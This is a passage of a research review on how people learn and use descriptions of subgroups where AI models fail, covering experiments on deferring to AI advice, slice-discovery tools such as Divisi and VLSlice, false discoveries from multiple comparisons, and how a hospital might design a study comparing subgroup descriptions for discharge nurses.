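Several experiments have tested these steps for one kind of decision, whether to follow an AI's advice. The subgroups are kinds of cases where the AI does badly, either in general or compared with the person it advises. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), people saw warnings about such subgroups while they worked. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), people wrote their own lessons from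 examples. In their 2023 study, Mozannar and colleagues taught people descriptions written by a language model. Stringham and colleagues reused those descriptions but asked people only whether they would use the AI.

| What people received | Remember | Recognise | Judge | Do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings displayed on the cases | Not tested | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| Lessons they wrote themselves, kept on screen | Not tested | Tested | Partly | Tested |
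| Lessons with ready-made descriptions | Tested | Tested | Partly | Tested |
| The same descriptions, with no need to solve the task | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not tested |

"Partly" means that the teaching included a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, so people had less to work out for themselves.

### Warnings on the cases themselves

Cabrera and colleagues recruited 225 people online and gave each of them one of three tasks: telling real hotel reviews from fake ones, naming what a satellite photograph showed, or naming a bird's species. In each task, some people worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the warnings. After the researchers excluded 16 people, mostly for failing an attention check, about 23 remained in each of the nine groups.

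The AI was a simulation with a fixed number of errors, and the researchers chose its weak groups by hand. For hotel reviews, the 30 cases were as follows:

| Cases | Number | AI's correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from the whole collection | 20 | 19 |
| Reviews of fewer than 50 words | 5 | 2 |
| Reviews with more than three exclamation marks | 5 | 1 |

The warning appeared next to every case from a weak group, with a message such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance", so people didn't have to remember a description or match a case to it.

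People with the AI and the warnings did better than people working alone, by about 14 percentage points for reviews and 8 for birds. For satellite photographs there was no significant difference, probably because people already got about 90% right without help. These comparisons measure the combined effect of the AI and the warnings. People who had both did not differ significantly in overall accuracy from people who had only the AI in any task, but with such small groups, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate benefit from the warnings.

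The warnings helped most clearly with woodpeckers. The AI usually confused red-bellied with red-headed woodpeckers, and people who saw only its answers did worse on these birds than people working alone. People who also saw the warnings avoided this loss. They could tell from the warning that the AI's answer was probably wrong and which species was probably right.

The warnings about reviews made no significant difference on the weak groups, although people could have acted on them just as easily. A review is either real or fake, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever a warning appeared, and accepted it otherwise, would have got 26 of 30 reviews right, or 87%. Warned participants averaged about 70%, slightly less than the AI's 73%. Cabrera and colleagues think people didn't know whether to override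 the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong. Perhaps participants took the warning as a reason to use their own judgement, but people working alone got only 56% of the reviews right.

Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to the cases without warnings, suggesting that people who know where an AI fails rely on it more everywhere else. On these cases, people who had the AI with warnings and people who had it without them both did better than unaided people in all three tasks. The researchers report no significant difference between the two AI groups, so the experiment does not establish this explanation, though it is plausible.

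The warnings also made no significant difference to how much people trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they wanted to use it again. A study that measured only opinions would have missed the effect on woodpeckers.

Warnings like these would probably matter less to overall accuracy in ordinary use, because cases from the weak groups would be rarer. The researchers told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right in 73% of the cases they saw. To reach 90% with the same ten weak cases, a session would have needed 130 cases, which the researchers thought too many. The weak groups would then have made up 8% of the cases instead of a third.

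### Lessons that people write for themselves

A warning can appear on the right case only if a computer can tell that the case belongs to the group. Otherwise people have to recognise such cases themselves. In the 2021 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, people read passages from Wikipedia and answered a question about each. They could write their own answer or let an AI answer, without first seeing what it would say. This AI was also simulated, and it was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others.

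Fifty people went through nine lessons. In each, they answered a question and learned whether they and the AI were right. They then saw two more examples from the edge of the group and ten typical words, and wrote down when to trust the AI. Their notes stayed on screen during the 15 test questions.

Only 25 of the 50 people wrote correct lessons. Another 14 described the wrong feature or a group that was too broad or too narrow, such as "AI is good at people" when the group was about musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. Among another 50 people, whose lessons used examples chosen and highlighted by LIME, only 14 wrote correct lessons.

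The researchers scored answers from 0 to 100 by how many words they shared with the right answer. People with correct lessons averaged 62.8, compared with 53.5 for people with incorrect lessons. The lessons may not have caused this difference, since someone who reads carefully enough to find the pattern is probably also better at answering questions about a passage.

Comparing people's choices with random ones shows more directly whether they used their lessons. The AI was right on 7 of each person's 15 questions, so anyone who pressed the button at random would have averaged about 47% on the questions they left to it. People with correct lessons averaged 53.4% on those questions, with a margin of error of 6.7 percentage points. Their choices of when to use the AI were barely distinguishable from chance, even though they had written down the right topics and could still read them. Mozannar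 and colleagues also observe that people often failed to follow their own recommendations.

Across all 50 people, the average score was about the same with lessons (58.2) as without them (57.6). The comparison put the lessons at a disadvantage, because people without them could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to accept it.

### Lessons with ready-made descriptions

Since half the participants had misdescribed the groups, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model write the descriptions in their 2023 study. They also replaced the simulated AI with real ones. In one task, people said whether blurred photographs taken from cars showed a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with help from GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI then used in ChatGPT.

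The algorithm searched for groups in which people would do better by changing how much they relied on the AI. For the traffic lights, it used the choices of 25 earlier participants. Each lesson then had three parts:

1. The person judged one case from the group, with the AI's answer in view.
2. The person learned whether they and the AI had been right.
3. The person saw the description of the group, a gallery of its members, the accuracy of people and of the AI on it, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

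At the end, people repeated the lessons they had got wrong. About 50 people took part in each condition, and the test had either 20 photographs or 15 exam questions. Some people, with or without prior lessons, saw the description and recommendation on screen during the test.

| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
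| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI and recommendations on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI, after lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 points compared with having the AI but no lessons (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). People who took the lessons were also faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. This is the best evidence from these experiments that people can learn machine-discovered groups and then make better decisions, because the participants had to complete all four steps without help on screen.

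Whether the descriptions caused the gain is less clear. Another 50 people took comparison lessons, which used groups found by Domino and stopped after the second part, so they included no descriptions, galleries or recommendations. These people got 80.4% right, 2.2 points less than people who took the full lessons, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Practice with feedback may therefore explain part of the gain. The two kinds of lesson also covered different groups, so even a large difference would not have isolated the effect of the descriptions.

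People with both lessons and on-screen recommendations did slightly worse than people with lessons only, though this too could be chance. They should have done better if the main obstacle had been remembering the groups or recognising their members, because the recommendations remove the need for both. On exam questions, people with only the recommendations scored 5 points lower than people without them and took 6 seconds longer per question. The difference in accuracy was not significant after correction.

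The people without lessons also had some information about the AI, because everyone saw a card that gave its accuracy on several subgroups. The card listed 86% for photographs with no traffic light and 62% for those with one to four, but a person can't use these figures without already knowing whether there is a traffic light. She could use the figure for photographs with no cars, 83%, but it is close to the AI's stated average of 78%. The lessons might have looked more useful if the comparison group had seen no card.

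The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was far better at these than the participants, which left few questions where people could gain by ignoring it. GPT-3.5 also gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. In some of these it wrote that it couldn't answer the question, so people could learn when to be careful without the lessons.

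### Which groups are worth teaching

Poor descriptions were one possible reason why the exam lessons had failed. Stringham and colleagues also considered whether GPT-3.5's errors simply followed no pattern worth teaching. To check this, they defined two quantities for any group of questions:

coverage = the AI's errors in the group ÷ all the AI's errors

error ratio = the AI's errors in the group ÷ the AI's correct answers in the group

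Coverage measures how many of the errors a person could avoid by learning about the group. The error ratio measures how strongly membership of the group points to an error. In an invented example, an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 200 wrong:

| Description | Questions that fit | Errors | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "requires complex problem solving" | 600 | 160 | 80% | 0.36 |
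| "asks for a probability" | 90 | 60 | 30% | 2.0 |
| "converts a date between calendars" | 5 | 4 | 2% | 4.0 |

The second description is the most useful to learn. The first covers most of the errors, but a person who avoided the AI on every question it fits would also give up 440 correct answers. The third is reliable, but she would almost never need it.

Stringham and colleagues used a cut-off of a third of the questions wrong, which corresponds to an error ratio of 0.5. They note that the right cut-off depends on the stakes, and that a doctor might want a warning about a group in which the AI is wrong only a quarter of the time.

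By this standard, GPT-3.5 had weaknesses worth teaching. Two subjects accounted for 37% of its errors on the health questions. All the mathematics subjects exceeded the cut-off, so the simplest lesson would have been not to use it for mathematics. On the same study's school mathematics problems, five skills accounted for 38% of GPT-3.5's errors. For the stronger GPT-4o, only one skill exceeded the cut-off, and it accounted for 11% of the errors, so learning it would have given people no warning of the other 89%. Lessons may therefore help less as models improve, unless researchers find patterns that the school skill labels don't capture.

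### Asking people to predict the AI's failures

The third possible reason was that the researchers had measured the wrong thing. Mozannar and colleagues measured team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right when a person decides with an AI's advice. Stringham and colleagues propose instead measuring failure anticipation, which is how accurately a person predicts whether the AI will get a case right. A person can do this without being able to solve the problem.

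They tried this with 20 people, using exam questions and descriptions from the 2023 study. For each of 20 questions, people chose whether they would use the AI, would not use it, or were uncertain. They then had lessons and answered the same questions again. Scores rose for 18 of the 20 people. The average gain was large compared with how much people's scores varied (a standardised difference, Cohen's d, of 0.88). The results differed greatly between subjects:

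| Questions | Correct before lessons | Correct after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Questions that fitted no description | 0% | 63% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

The falls at the bottom of the table probably occurred because people misjudged which cases belong to a group. None of the descriptions mentioned moral scenarios, but one recommended using the AI for questions related to sociology, and Stringham and colleagues suggest that people thought this included moral questions. People predicted that the AI would fail on 16 of the moral questions before the lessons, and on only 3 afterwards. They may also have applied a warning about "math" and calculations to statistics and machine learning. A vague description can therefore mislead people about cases outside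 the group, and a test that used only the group's members would not reveal this.

The overall gain is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers marked answers by whether they followed the lessons, not by whether GPT-3.5 got the question right. For a question that fitted no description, the correct choice was "uncertain". Nobody could have known this before the lessons, so the score on these questions was 0%. It rose to 63% afterwards. If five of each person's 20 questions were of this kind, as the researchers' account implies, that rise alone would add about 16 points to the average score. The whole gain was 20 points for people without a graduate background in computer science and 11 points for the others.

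The study also had no group that answered the questions twice without lessons, so some of the improvement could come from thinking about the same questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but after rewriting the instructions, they trusted only two of six people to have understood the task. The study shows that people can learn such descriptions and apply many of them, but it doesn't show that they became this much better at predicting the AI's actual errors.

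### When spotting a failure makes the answer worse

Even with perfect marking, the two measures can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, a person answers 100 questions with an AI's help, 20 of which fit a known failure pattern. The AI gets 40% of those 20 right and 80% of the rest. The person would get only 35% of the 20 right on her own.

| What she does | Correct predictions about the AI | Correct final answers |
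|---|---|---|
| Expects the AI to be right and always follows it | 72 | 72 |
| Expects it to fail on the pattern and answers those 20 herself | 76 | 71 |

In the second row, she is right to expect the AI to fail on 12 of the 20 questions, so her predictions improve. But she answers only 7 of the 20 correctly, and the AI would have answered 8, so the team's accuracy falls even though she has learned the pattern perfectly.

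The pattern would still count as worth teaching under the cut-off Stringham and colleagues used, since its error ratio is 12 ÷ 8, or 1.5. That ratio depends only on the AI's performance. Mozannar and colleagues' algorithm also uses people's performance, so it would not recommend that she ignore the AI here.

Anticipating the AI's failures becomes valuable when she has a third option besides accepting its answer or giving her own. If she could pass the 20 questions to a colleague who gets 90% of them right, the total would rise from 72 to 82. An experiment that offers only the first two options can't measure this benefit. But a good score for failure anticipation doesn't show that decisions will improve, so a study that claims better decisions also has to measure them. Stringham and colleagues acknowledge the open problem of how to guide people who know they shouldn't use the AI but can't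 do the task themselves.

Team accuracy is more informative when researchers calculate it separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one form of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but the 5.3-point change on questions it had answered wrongly was not significant. The overall average would have hidden that people benefited mainly where the AI was already right.

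Studies can also count the decisions that advice changed for better or worse. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) did this for a legal task by comparing people with and without an AI's recommendations. Wrong recommendations led to some errors that unassisted people had avoided, but correct ones prevented more errors than that.

The balance can also depend on who receives the advice. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, novices accepted more of the AI's wrong suggestions, while experts rejected more of its correct ones. In most conditions, people with the AI were less accurate than the AI alone. Novices might benefit from a warning about subgroups where the AI does poorly, and experts might benefit more from a description of where it is reliable.

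### Understanding a model without noticing the unusual case

People can understand how a model works and still fail to notice a case it handles badly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues studied this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people (*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, 2018). Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up weighted features, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Some saw the weights, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two or eight features, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for the flats in the main comparisons.

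People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, so they understood it best in the sense of forward simulation. But on ordinary flats, they followed their model no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model followed theirs. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted their model's predicted price.

The researchers also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it didn't account for how many bathrooms a flat of that size would normally have. In the first, second and fourth experiments, people who could see the model's weights, including the one on bathrooms, corrected this error less than people who couldn't.

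In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. Perhaps they had already noticed the odd combination of rooms. The fourth experiment tested this explanation by showing some people a message that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These people corrected the price more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

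Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the flat itself. They tested laypeople on only one kind of model, and the participants saw a list of weights, not a description of a subgroup. But flats with more bathrooms than bedrooms are in effect a subgroup, and the message worked much like the warning about woodpeckers. It drew people's attention to the case as they decided, which a clear account of the model had not done.

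### Other ways to act on a subgroup

An engineer who uses a slice to collect new training data has an easier task than someone who has to recognise its members one by one, because she can read the description once, take her time and check it against examples. A study of her task should measure how much better the retrained model does on new cases, inside and outside the slice. Retraining of this kind generally helped in the Deblinder study. Mozannar and colleagues mention a later tool, AdaTest, that also lets people find groups of errors and retrain the model on them.

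Repairing the model would make warnings about the slice unnecessary, but it isn't always practical. Cabrera and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said that fixing one problem often caused the model to fail in other ways. The data needed for a repair can also be expensive or hard to find. They therefore see warnings as a temporary measure to use while developers work on the fault, and to update whenever the model changes.

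People can also write a rule in advance for which cases to leave to the AI, which Mozannar and colleagues call conditional delegation. A computer then applies the rule, so nobody has to remember it or recognise the cases. But a mistake in the rule affects every case it covers, and nobody may be checking those cases closely enough to notice.

When a subgroup guides treatment, the last step matters most. In the earlier hospital example, follow-up calls worked equally well for everyone, and phoning the 400 patients who fitted the rule prevented about 20 readmissions, compared with about 8 for 400 patients picked at random. Suppose instead that calls prevent only one in 20 readmissions among older people who live alone, because they need someone to bring food and medicine. The nurse could remember the rule, recognise every patient who fits it and make all 400 calls, but would prevent about 6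 readmissions, fewer than by phoning at random.

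## Reading many subgroups at once

Subgroup-discovery algorithms usually return a list of subgroups. Even if each description is clear, a nurse who can understand one may struggle with fifty, because the nurse also has to work out how the subgroups relate to one another and which might be flukes.

### Rules that share most of their members

Overlap means that one case belongs to several subgroups. The 82-year-old woman who lives alone and goes home on a Friday fits both the hospital rule and the broader description "aged 70 or over AND lives alone". Redundancy is an extreme form of overlap, in which a list contains nearly the same subgroup several times under different descriptions. *Divisi* (Sivaraman, Li and Perer, 2025) gives an example from census data, where "married" and "husband" are different features but pick out many of the same people.

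Suppose the hospital's algorithm returns its usual rule and also "aged 70 or over AND discharged on a Friday AND no carer on file". In this invented example, the two rules share most of their members:

| Stays | Number | Readmissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the "lives alone" rule | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Fit the "no carer" rule | 390 | 117 | 30% |
| Fit both | 360 | 108 | 30% |
| Fit at least one | 430 | 129 | 30% |

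Of the 430 stays that fit at least one rule, 84% fit both. Together the rules account for 129 of the hospital's 1,200 readmissions, but a manager who adds up the two lines of the list will think they account for 237. Patients who fit both rules have the same 30% readmission rate as those who fit only the first, but a nurse may assume they are at greater risk.

In other data, cases that belong to two subgroups really are different. Sivaraman and colleagues analysed requests to language models, each with two answers that people had rated as safe or unsafe. One answer was safe and the other unsafe for 15.9% of all requests, 29% of those that asked for addresses, and over 38% of those that asked for addresses and contained "try" or "trying". A reader can't work out the rate for cases in both subgroups from the rates of the two subgroups, so a list has to give it separately.

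A reader sometimes needs a second description of the same members, and Bach's algorithm searches for these. For example, a nurse whose records show carers but not living arrangements could use the "no carer" rule to find nearly the same patients. The list should present that rule as an alternative description, not as a second discovery.

Alternative descriptions also show that there may be too little data to tell which feature matters. Only 40 stays fit the "lives alone" rule but not the "no carer" rule, and only 30 fit "no carer" but not "lives alone". With so few stays, the margins of error on their readmission rates are about 14 and 16 percentage points, so the hospital can't tell whether living alone or lacking a carer matters more.

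### Watching practitioners use a list

In three studies, practitioners thought aloud as they used a tool or watched a demonstration of one. Sivaraman and colleagues studied Divisi, a tool for finding and comparing rules. *Model ChangeLists* (Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated lists of slices on which commercial AI services had improved or got worse after an update. *VLSlice* (Slyman, Kahng and Lee, 2023) tested a tool for collecting groups of photographs that an AI model treats similarly.

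| | Divisi | ChangeLists | VLSlice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 13 data scientists | 8 engineers, product managers, data scientists and open-source developers | 22 people with training or experience in machine learning |
| Task | Find groups of dissatisfied airline passengers, then groups on which a model makes errors | Follow a demonstration and comment on it | Collect photographs that a model links unusually strongly or weakly with "CEO" or "nice house" |
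| What the researchers recorded | Comments and actions | Comments and interview answers | Comments, ratings, and the size and coherence of the groups |
| Comparison | None | None | A plain sorted list |

The Divisi participants worked with a survey of 129,880 passengers, 57% of whom were dissatisfied. They could re-rank and edit a table of rules, and plot the subgroups on a map that showed which ones overlapped.

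Six of the 13 participants began by scanning the table for features that recurred, such as poor Wi-Fi. Redundancy makes this approach unreliable, because a feature may recur either when it matters in many separate groups or when the algorithm has returned several versions of the same group.

The map helped six of the nine people who used it find and drop subgroups that covered almost the same passengers as others. One participant started with the top five subgroups and found that three of them captured the same population. Another thought the chosen subgroups were representative until the map showed how many errors fell outside all of them.

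However, the people who used the map to choose subgroups were mainly those with more experience of subgroup analysis, and six of the 13 found the map hard to understand at first. Five also had trouble with the controls for ranking the rules by error rate, size or simplicity. Studies may therefore need to test whether people understand the display, even if it makes a list easier to interpret.

The study also showed what people wanted to check. Four participants had expected delays to be a major cause of dissatisfaction and were surprised that the rules rarely mentioned them. One of the four wrote a rule for long delays and compared its rate with those of the other rules. Five participants wondered whether some features appeared by chance or through a spurious correlation, but the tool gave them no way to test this.

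Nobody checked whether the participants' conclusions about the passengers were true. Eight of the 13 said that Divisi would make it easier and faster to decide which variables to focus on, but this was their opinion after using it for less than an hour. Sivaraman and colleagues say they didn't compare Divisi with another tool because data scientists have no standard one for this work. A plain ranked list of the same rules would still have been a useful comparison.

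### A demonstration can't reveal misreadings

Eyuboglu and colleagues adapted Domino to find cases where two versions of a service gave different answers. They applied it to six services, comparing versions from 2020 to 2022. Google's image tagger, for example, improved on average, but its accuracy at tagging people in black-and-white photographs fell by 17.7 points.

The researchers demonstrated the list for this service in 45-minute interviews. Six of the eight participants thought reporting results by slice was a good way to communicate changes. All eight agreed that such a list could persuade them to stay with an old version, though the interviewers had asked them directly whether it could. One participant felt better informed but overwhelmed by the number of pictures, and wanted a summary. Another doubted that someone new to the task and the data could draw any conclusion from the list.

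The participants had little opportunity to misread a slice because the researchers operated the tool and explained the slices, but the lists would be easy to misread. Google's accuracy fell by more than 60 points on a slice named "stop signs", which the researchers estimated contained only 63% of the photographs of stop signs. Accuracy may have fallen less on the rest, since the algorithm forms slices partly by how the answers changed. A reader who sees only the name and the number would probably assume that accuracy fell that much on all stop signs.

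A reader could also mistake the list for a complete account of the update. The slices explained only 12.4% of the variation across images in how performance changed for Google's service, and 5.3% for Microsoft's.

### A tool compared with a sorted list

The VLSlice study had a control group, so it can say more about whether the tool helped. Participants examined how CLIP matches photographs with captions. VLSlice ranks 3,000 photographs by how well they fit "a photo of a person", ranks them again for "a photo of a CEO", and calculates for each one:

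change = percentile for "CEO" − percentile for "person"

A photograph that rises from the 40th percentile to the 90th scores +0.5. People using VLSlice saw clusters of similar photographs with similar scores. They could also ask for more clusters like the ones they had chosen, including similar-looking clusters whose scores had the opposite sign. The control group saw the photographs in a single list, sorted by score. Everyone had 15 minutes for "CEO" and 15 for "nice house".

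People using VLSlice collected about 85 more photographs per task, but not significantly more groups. To measure coherence, the researchers gave annotators a version of the intruder test. Annotators saw eight photographs from a group, up to two of which had been replaced with similar-looking photographs from the same person's other groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, groups made with VLSlice scored about 0.22 higher. Annotators also looked for photographs that participants should have included but had missed, and the difference was not significant.

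The most revealing mistake was that many control participants named a group "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. Someone who read that name would conclude that CLIP associates formal clothes with CEOs, although nobody had looked at women in formal clothes. One VLSlice user made a similar group but noticed the problem using the tool's extra features, renamed the group "men in suits" and searched for women's formal wear separately.

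Slyman and colleagues describe the control group's confidence as unfounded. These participants rated the coherence of their own groups at 5.1 out of 7, although the groups scored only 0.42 for "CEO" and 0.20 for "nice house" on the annotators' test. The "formal wear" groups support this criticism, but the scores are harder to interpret because the replacements were hard to spot by design and the researchers don't report what a perfectly coherent group would have scored.

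The comparison is good evidence that VLSlice helps people build larger and more coherent groups than a bare list does. It can't show which feature made the difference, because the control group had no clusters, search, filters or suggestions. The researchers also didn't test the participants' conclusions about CLIP on new photographs.

### How chance fills a list

The five Divisi participants who worried about chance had good reason to, because the risk of a false finding grows with the number of subgroups a person looks at. Suppose a hospital tests 100 subgroups, none of which really differs, and the test wrongly flags such a subgroup 5% of the time. The hospital should expect about five false findings. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%.

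False findings remain a problem even when some subgroups really differ. If ten of the 100 subgroups really differ and the test detects eight of them, it will also flag about 4.5 of the other 90, so more than a third of the findings will be false. If only two really differ and the test is equally sensitive, about three quarters of the findings will be false.

Redundant rules make false findings more convincing. If a rule stands out only by luck, another rule that covers most of the same patients will probably stand out too. A reader who sees both may take the second as confirmation of the first, even though they rely on mostly the same data.

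These figures also assume that someone chose the 100 subgroups without looking at the outcome, whereas an algorithm uses the outcome to choose them. If it searches 1.3 million combinations of conditions, about 65,000 could pass a 5% test by chance, more than enough to fill any list. Chance produces more extreme rates in smaller groups. If the hospital's overall readmission rate is 12%, the highest rate among a million random groups of 400 stays would be about 20%, so chance alone is very unlikely to explain the rule's 30%. Among a million random groups of 40 stays, the highest rate would be about 40%.

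Divisi reduces this risk by searching for subgroups in one part of the data and displaying their rates from another. This corrects for the algorithm's selection but not the user's. A user who re-ranks the list and keeps the most extreme subgroups is selecting on the second part of the data, so she needs new data to check them.

### How many of people's findings are false

To measure how often people report chance patterns, researchers need to know which patterns in the data are real. Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) created artificial data for this purpose in *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*. Participants explored the data freely with a visual tool and reported any observations they considered reliable. The researchers turned each observation into a testable statement, and over 60% were false.

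Zgraggen and colleagues also tried a statistical correction that needs no new data. It worked about as well as checking the findings on a separate dataset, but it required a count of every comparison the person had made, including those that produced no finding. Someone who reports three interesting subgroups usually can't say how many others she looked at, so a tool would have to record them.

The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to lists of subgroups, because the participants were exploring charts and the share of false findings depends heavily on how many real patterns the data contain, as the hospital example shows. In a later study by Leilani Battle and Jeffrey Heer, people answered specific questions with the charting software Tableau, and at most 25% of their answers were wrong. This is a different measure because it counts errors among all answers, not only among reported discoveries.

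In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) raise two further objections. The participants faced no penalty for reporting a false pattern, so they may have tried to report as many patterns as possible. That could be sensible for an engineer who will test every reported pattern on new data anyway. The charts also didn't show margins of error, which people need to judge whether a pattern is reliable.

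Their own experiment addressed both points. They showed 180 online participants 12, 16 or 20 graphs at a time, each based on 20 of the 200 stores in a sales region. Participants had to pick out the regions that were profitable on average. They earned 50 points for correctly marking a region as profitable and lost 150 for wrongly doing so. Some saw a dot for each store, and others saw the average with an interval or a curve that showed its uncertainty.

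| How people or programs decided | Share of "profitable" regions that were not |
|---|---|
| People who saw intervals | 39% |
| People who saw curves | 34% |
| A statistical test on each graph, with no correction | 43% to 46% |
| The same test, corrected for the number of graphs | 5% to 17% |

People who saw only dots did worse than the uncorrected test. Displaying uncertainty helped, but people who saw it still made far more false discoveries than the corrected test did. All participants played for points, so the experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed.

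The participants' chance of wrongly marking a region as profitable stayed about the same whether they saw 12 graphs or 20, so they apparently didn't become stricter as the number of graphs grew, the way a corrected test does. Thirty-seven of the 180 said they had adjusted their strategy, mostly in response to losing points, but only two described anything like allowing in advance for the number of graphs. Nurses or engineers reading a list of subgroups don't get a score after each page, so they would have even less reason to become more cautious as the list gets longer.

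## How to design a study of subgroup understanding

Suppose the hospital already runs a subgroup-discovery algorithm, and the developers of a new one say its subgroups are easier to understand. The hospital wants to know whether this is true before it switches. Both algorithms search the records of the same 10,000 stays and return rules. A language model then rewrites each rule as a sentence for the discharge nurses, so that "aged 70 or over AND discharged on a Friday AND lives alone" becomes "older patients living alone who go home just before the weekend".

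### The claim and the result that would refute it

The developers could defend "easier to understand" against almost any result, because they haven't said what the nurses should be able to do. The nurses will use the sentences to decide which patients to phone, so of the abilities that "understanding" can mean, the one to test is sorting. The claim then becomes:

> Discharge nurses sort new patients more accurately with the new algorithm's descriptions than with the current algorithm's.

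The hospital also has to decide how large an improvement would justify switching. Suppose it chooses 20 percentage points. With the numbers of nurses and subgroups worked out below, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the study could end in one of three ways:

| Observed advantage of the new algorithm | Plausible range | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 18 points | 5 to 31 | The new descriptions are better. |
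| 2 points | −11 to 15 | Any advantage is too small to justify switching. |
| 10 points | −3 to 23 | The study can't tell. |

If the hospital had not set a minimum, the developers could blame any disappointing result on the study's size. They can't do that in the second case, because even the top of the range is below 20 points.

An algorithm can be better than its rival and still not be good enough. If missing a patient is dangerous, the hospital should also set a minimum accuracy for the new descriptions, such as 90%.

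### Drawing the subgroups at random

To avoid testing only clear examples, the researchers should take every subgroup each algorithm returns, remove any with nearly the same members as a higher-ranked one, and pick 30 at random from each list. They should keep dull and badly worded subgroups, because the nurses would receive those too. If the hospital would print only each algorithm's top 20, the claim is about those 20, and the researchers can test them all.

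The researchers should publish both lists and the generator's starting number so that anyone can repeat the draw. This is unusual. *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined*, by Uri Simonsohn, Andres Montealegre and Ioannis Evangelidis, says that materials for psychology experiments are typically chosen in an unsystematic, undocumented and irreproducible way. It recommends dividing the possible materials into types and sampling from each. For the hospital, the types could be rules with two, three and four conditions. If a third of an algorithm's rules have four conditions, then ten of the 30 rules drawn from it should have four as well. Otherwise one algorithm might get unusually short rules by chance.

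### What to compare the descriptions with

For a fair comparison, the same language model should rewrite both algorithms' rules with the same instructions, and the nurses should see the results in the same layout. Suh and colleagues found evaluations that compared a new explanation with a clearly worse one, such as one with grammatical errors or logical flaws, so almost any method would have won.

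The main comparison shows which algorithm does better but not why. Four others can help to explain the result:

| Comparison | What participants see | What the researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions written by people | A senior nurse's sentence for the same rule | Whether the language model's wording is at fault |
| The rule itself | The three conditions in plain words | How much accuracy the sentence costs |
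| No description | Only the patients, with the question of whether each belongs to a group that is often readmitted | How far general knowledge gets people |
| Random groups | The language model's sentence for 400 stays picked at random | Whether the test has a flaw, and whether ratings mean anything |

If nurses sort 65% of patients correctly without a description and 70% with one, they have learned very little from it.

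If the groups are random and half the test patients are members, nobody can score above 50% on average, because nothing in the records determines who belongs. A much higher score would mean the test has a flaw, such as a different date format in members' records. The language model will still write a fluent sentence for each random group. If nurses rate these sentences as clear as the real ones, their ratings are weak evidence of whether a subgroup is real.

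Each extra comparison needs its own participants. A hospital that can spare only 80 nurses should use them all for the main comparison and run the other comparisons with students.

### Patients with known answers

The original rule determines which answers are correct. The researchers should choose test patients whose stays began after the search, so that neither the algorithm nor the language model has used their records.

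A nurse can fully understand a subgroup's rule even if the subgroup's high readmission rate was a fluke, and the rule doesn't show whether it was. The researchers should therefore recalculate each subgroup's rate from the later stays and print it with the description. They should keep subgroups whose high rates were flukes in the sorting test, because the nurses would receive them in practice, but report how many there were.

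Planted subgroups are more useful when there is no rule, for example when nurses see only a set of members' records and must work out what the members share. To plant one, the researchers copy the database, shuffle the readmissions among the stays, and choose a group of 400, such as patients who arrived by ambulance at night. They then set the readmission rate to 30% inside the group and 11.25% outside it, which keeps the overall rate at 12%. Because they planted the group themselves, they know what a reader should find. But planted groups tend to be tidier than real ones, so good results with them may not carry over to real groups.

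For each description, a nurse sorts four patients from a mixture of four kinds:

- a typical member;
- a member close to a limit, such as a man of 71;
- a near miss, who meets every condition but one;
- a patient who fits none of the algorithm's descriptions.

Across the whole test, half the patients are members of the subgroup described. The number of members varies from one description to the next, so a nurse who has already said yes twice can't work out the remaining answers by counting.

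Patients outside the subgroup matter even more on a ward, where they are the great majority. Suppose a nurse recognises 90% of members and rejects 90% of everyone else, which gives her a test score of 90%. If 400 of 10,000 stays belong to the subgroup, she would pick out 360 of them but also 960 of the other 9,600, so nearly three quarters of the patients on her list wouldn't belong there. The researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for members and for each kind of outsider.

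### Who should take part

| Participants | What success would show | What else failure could mean |
|---|---|---|
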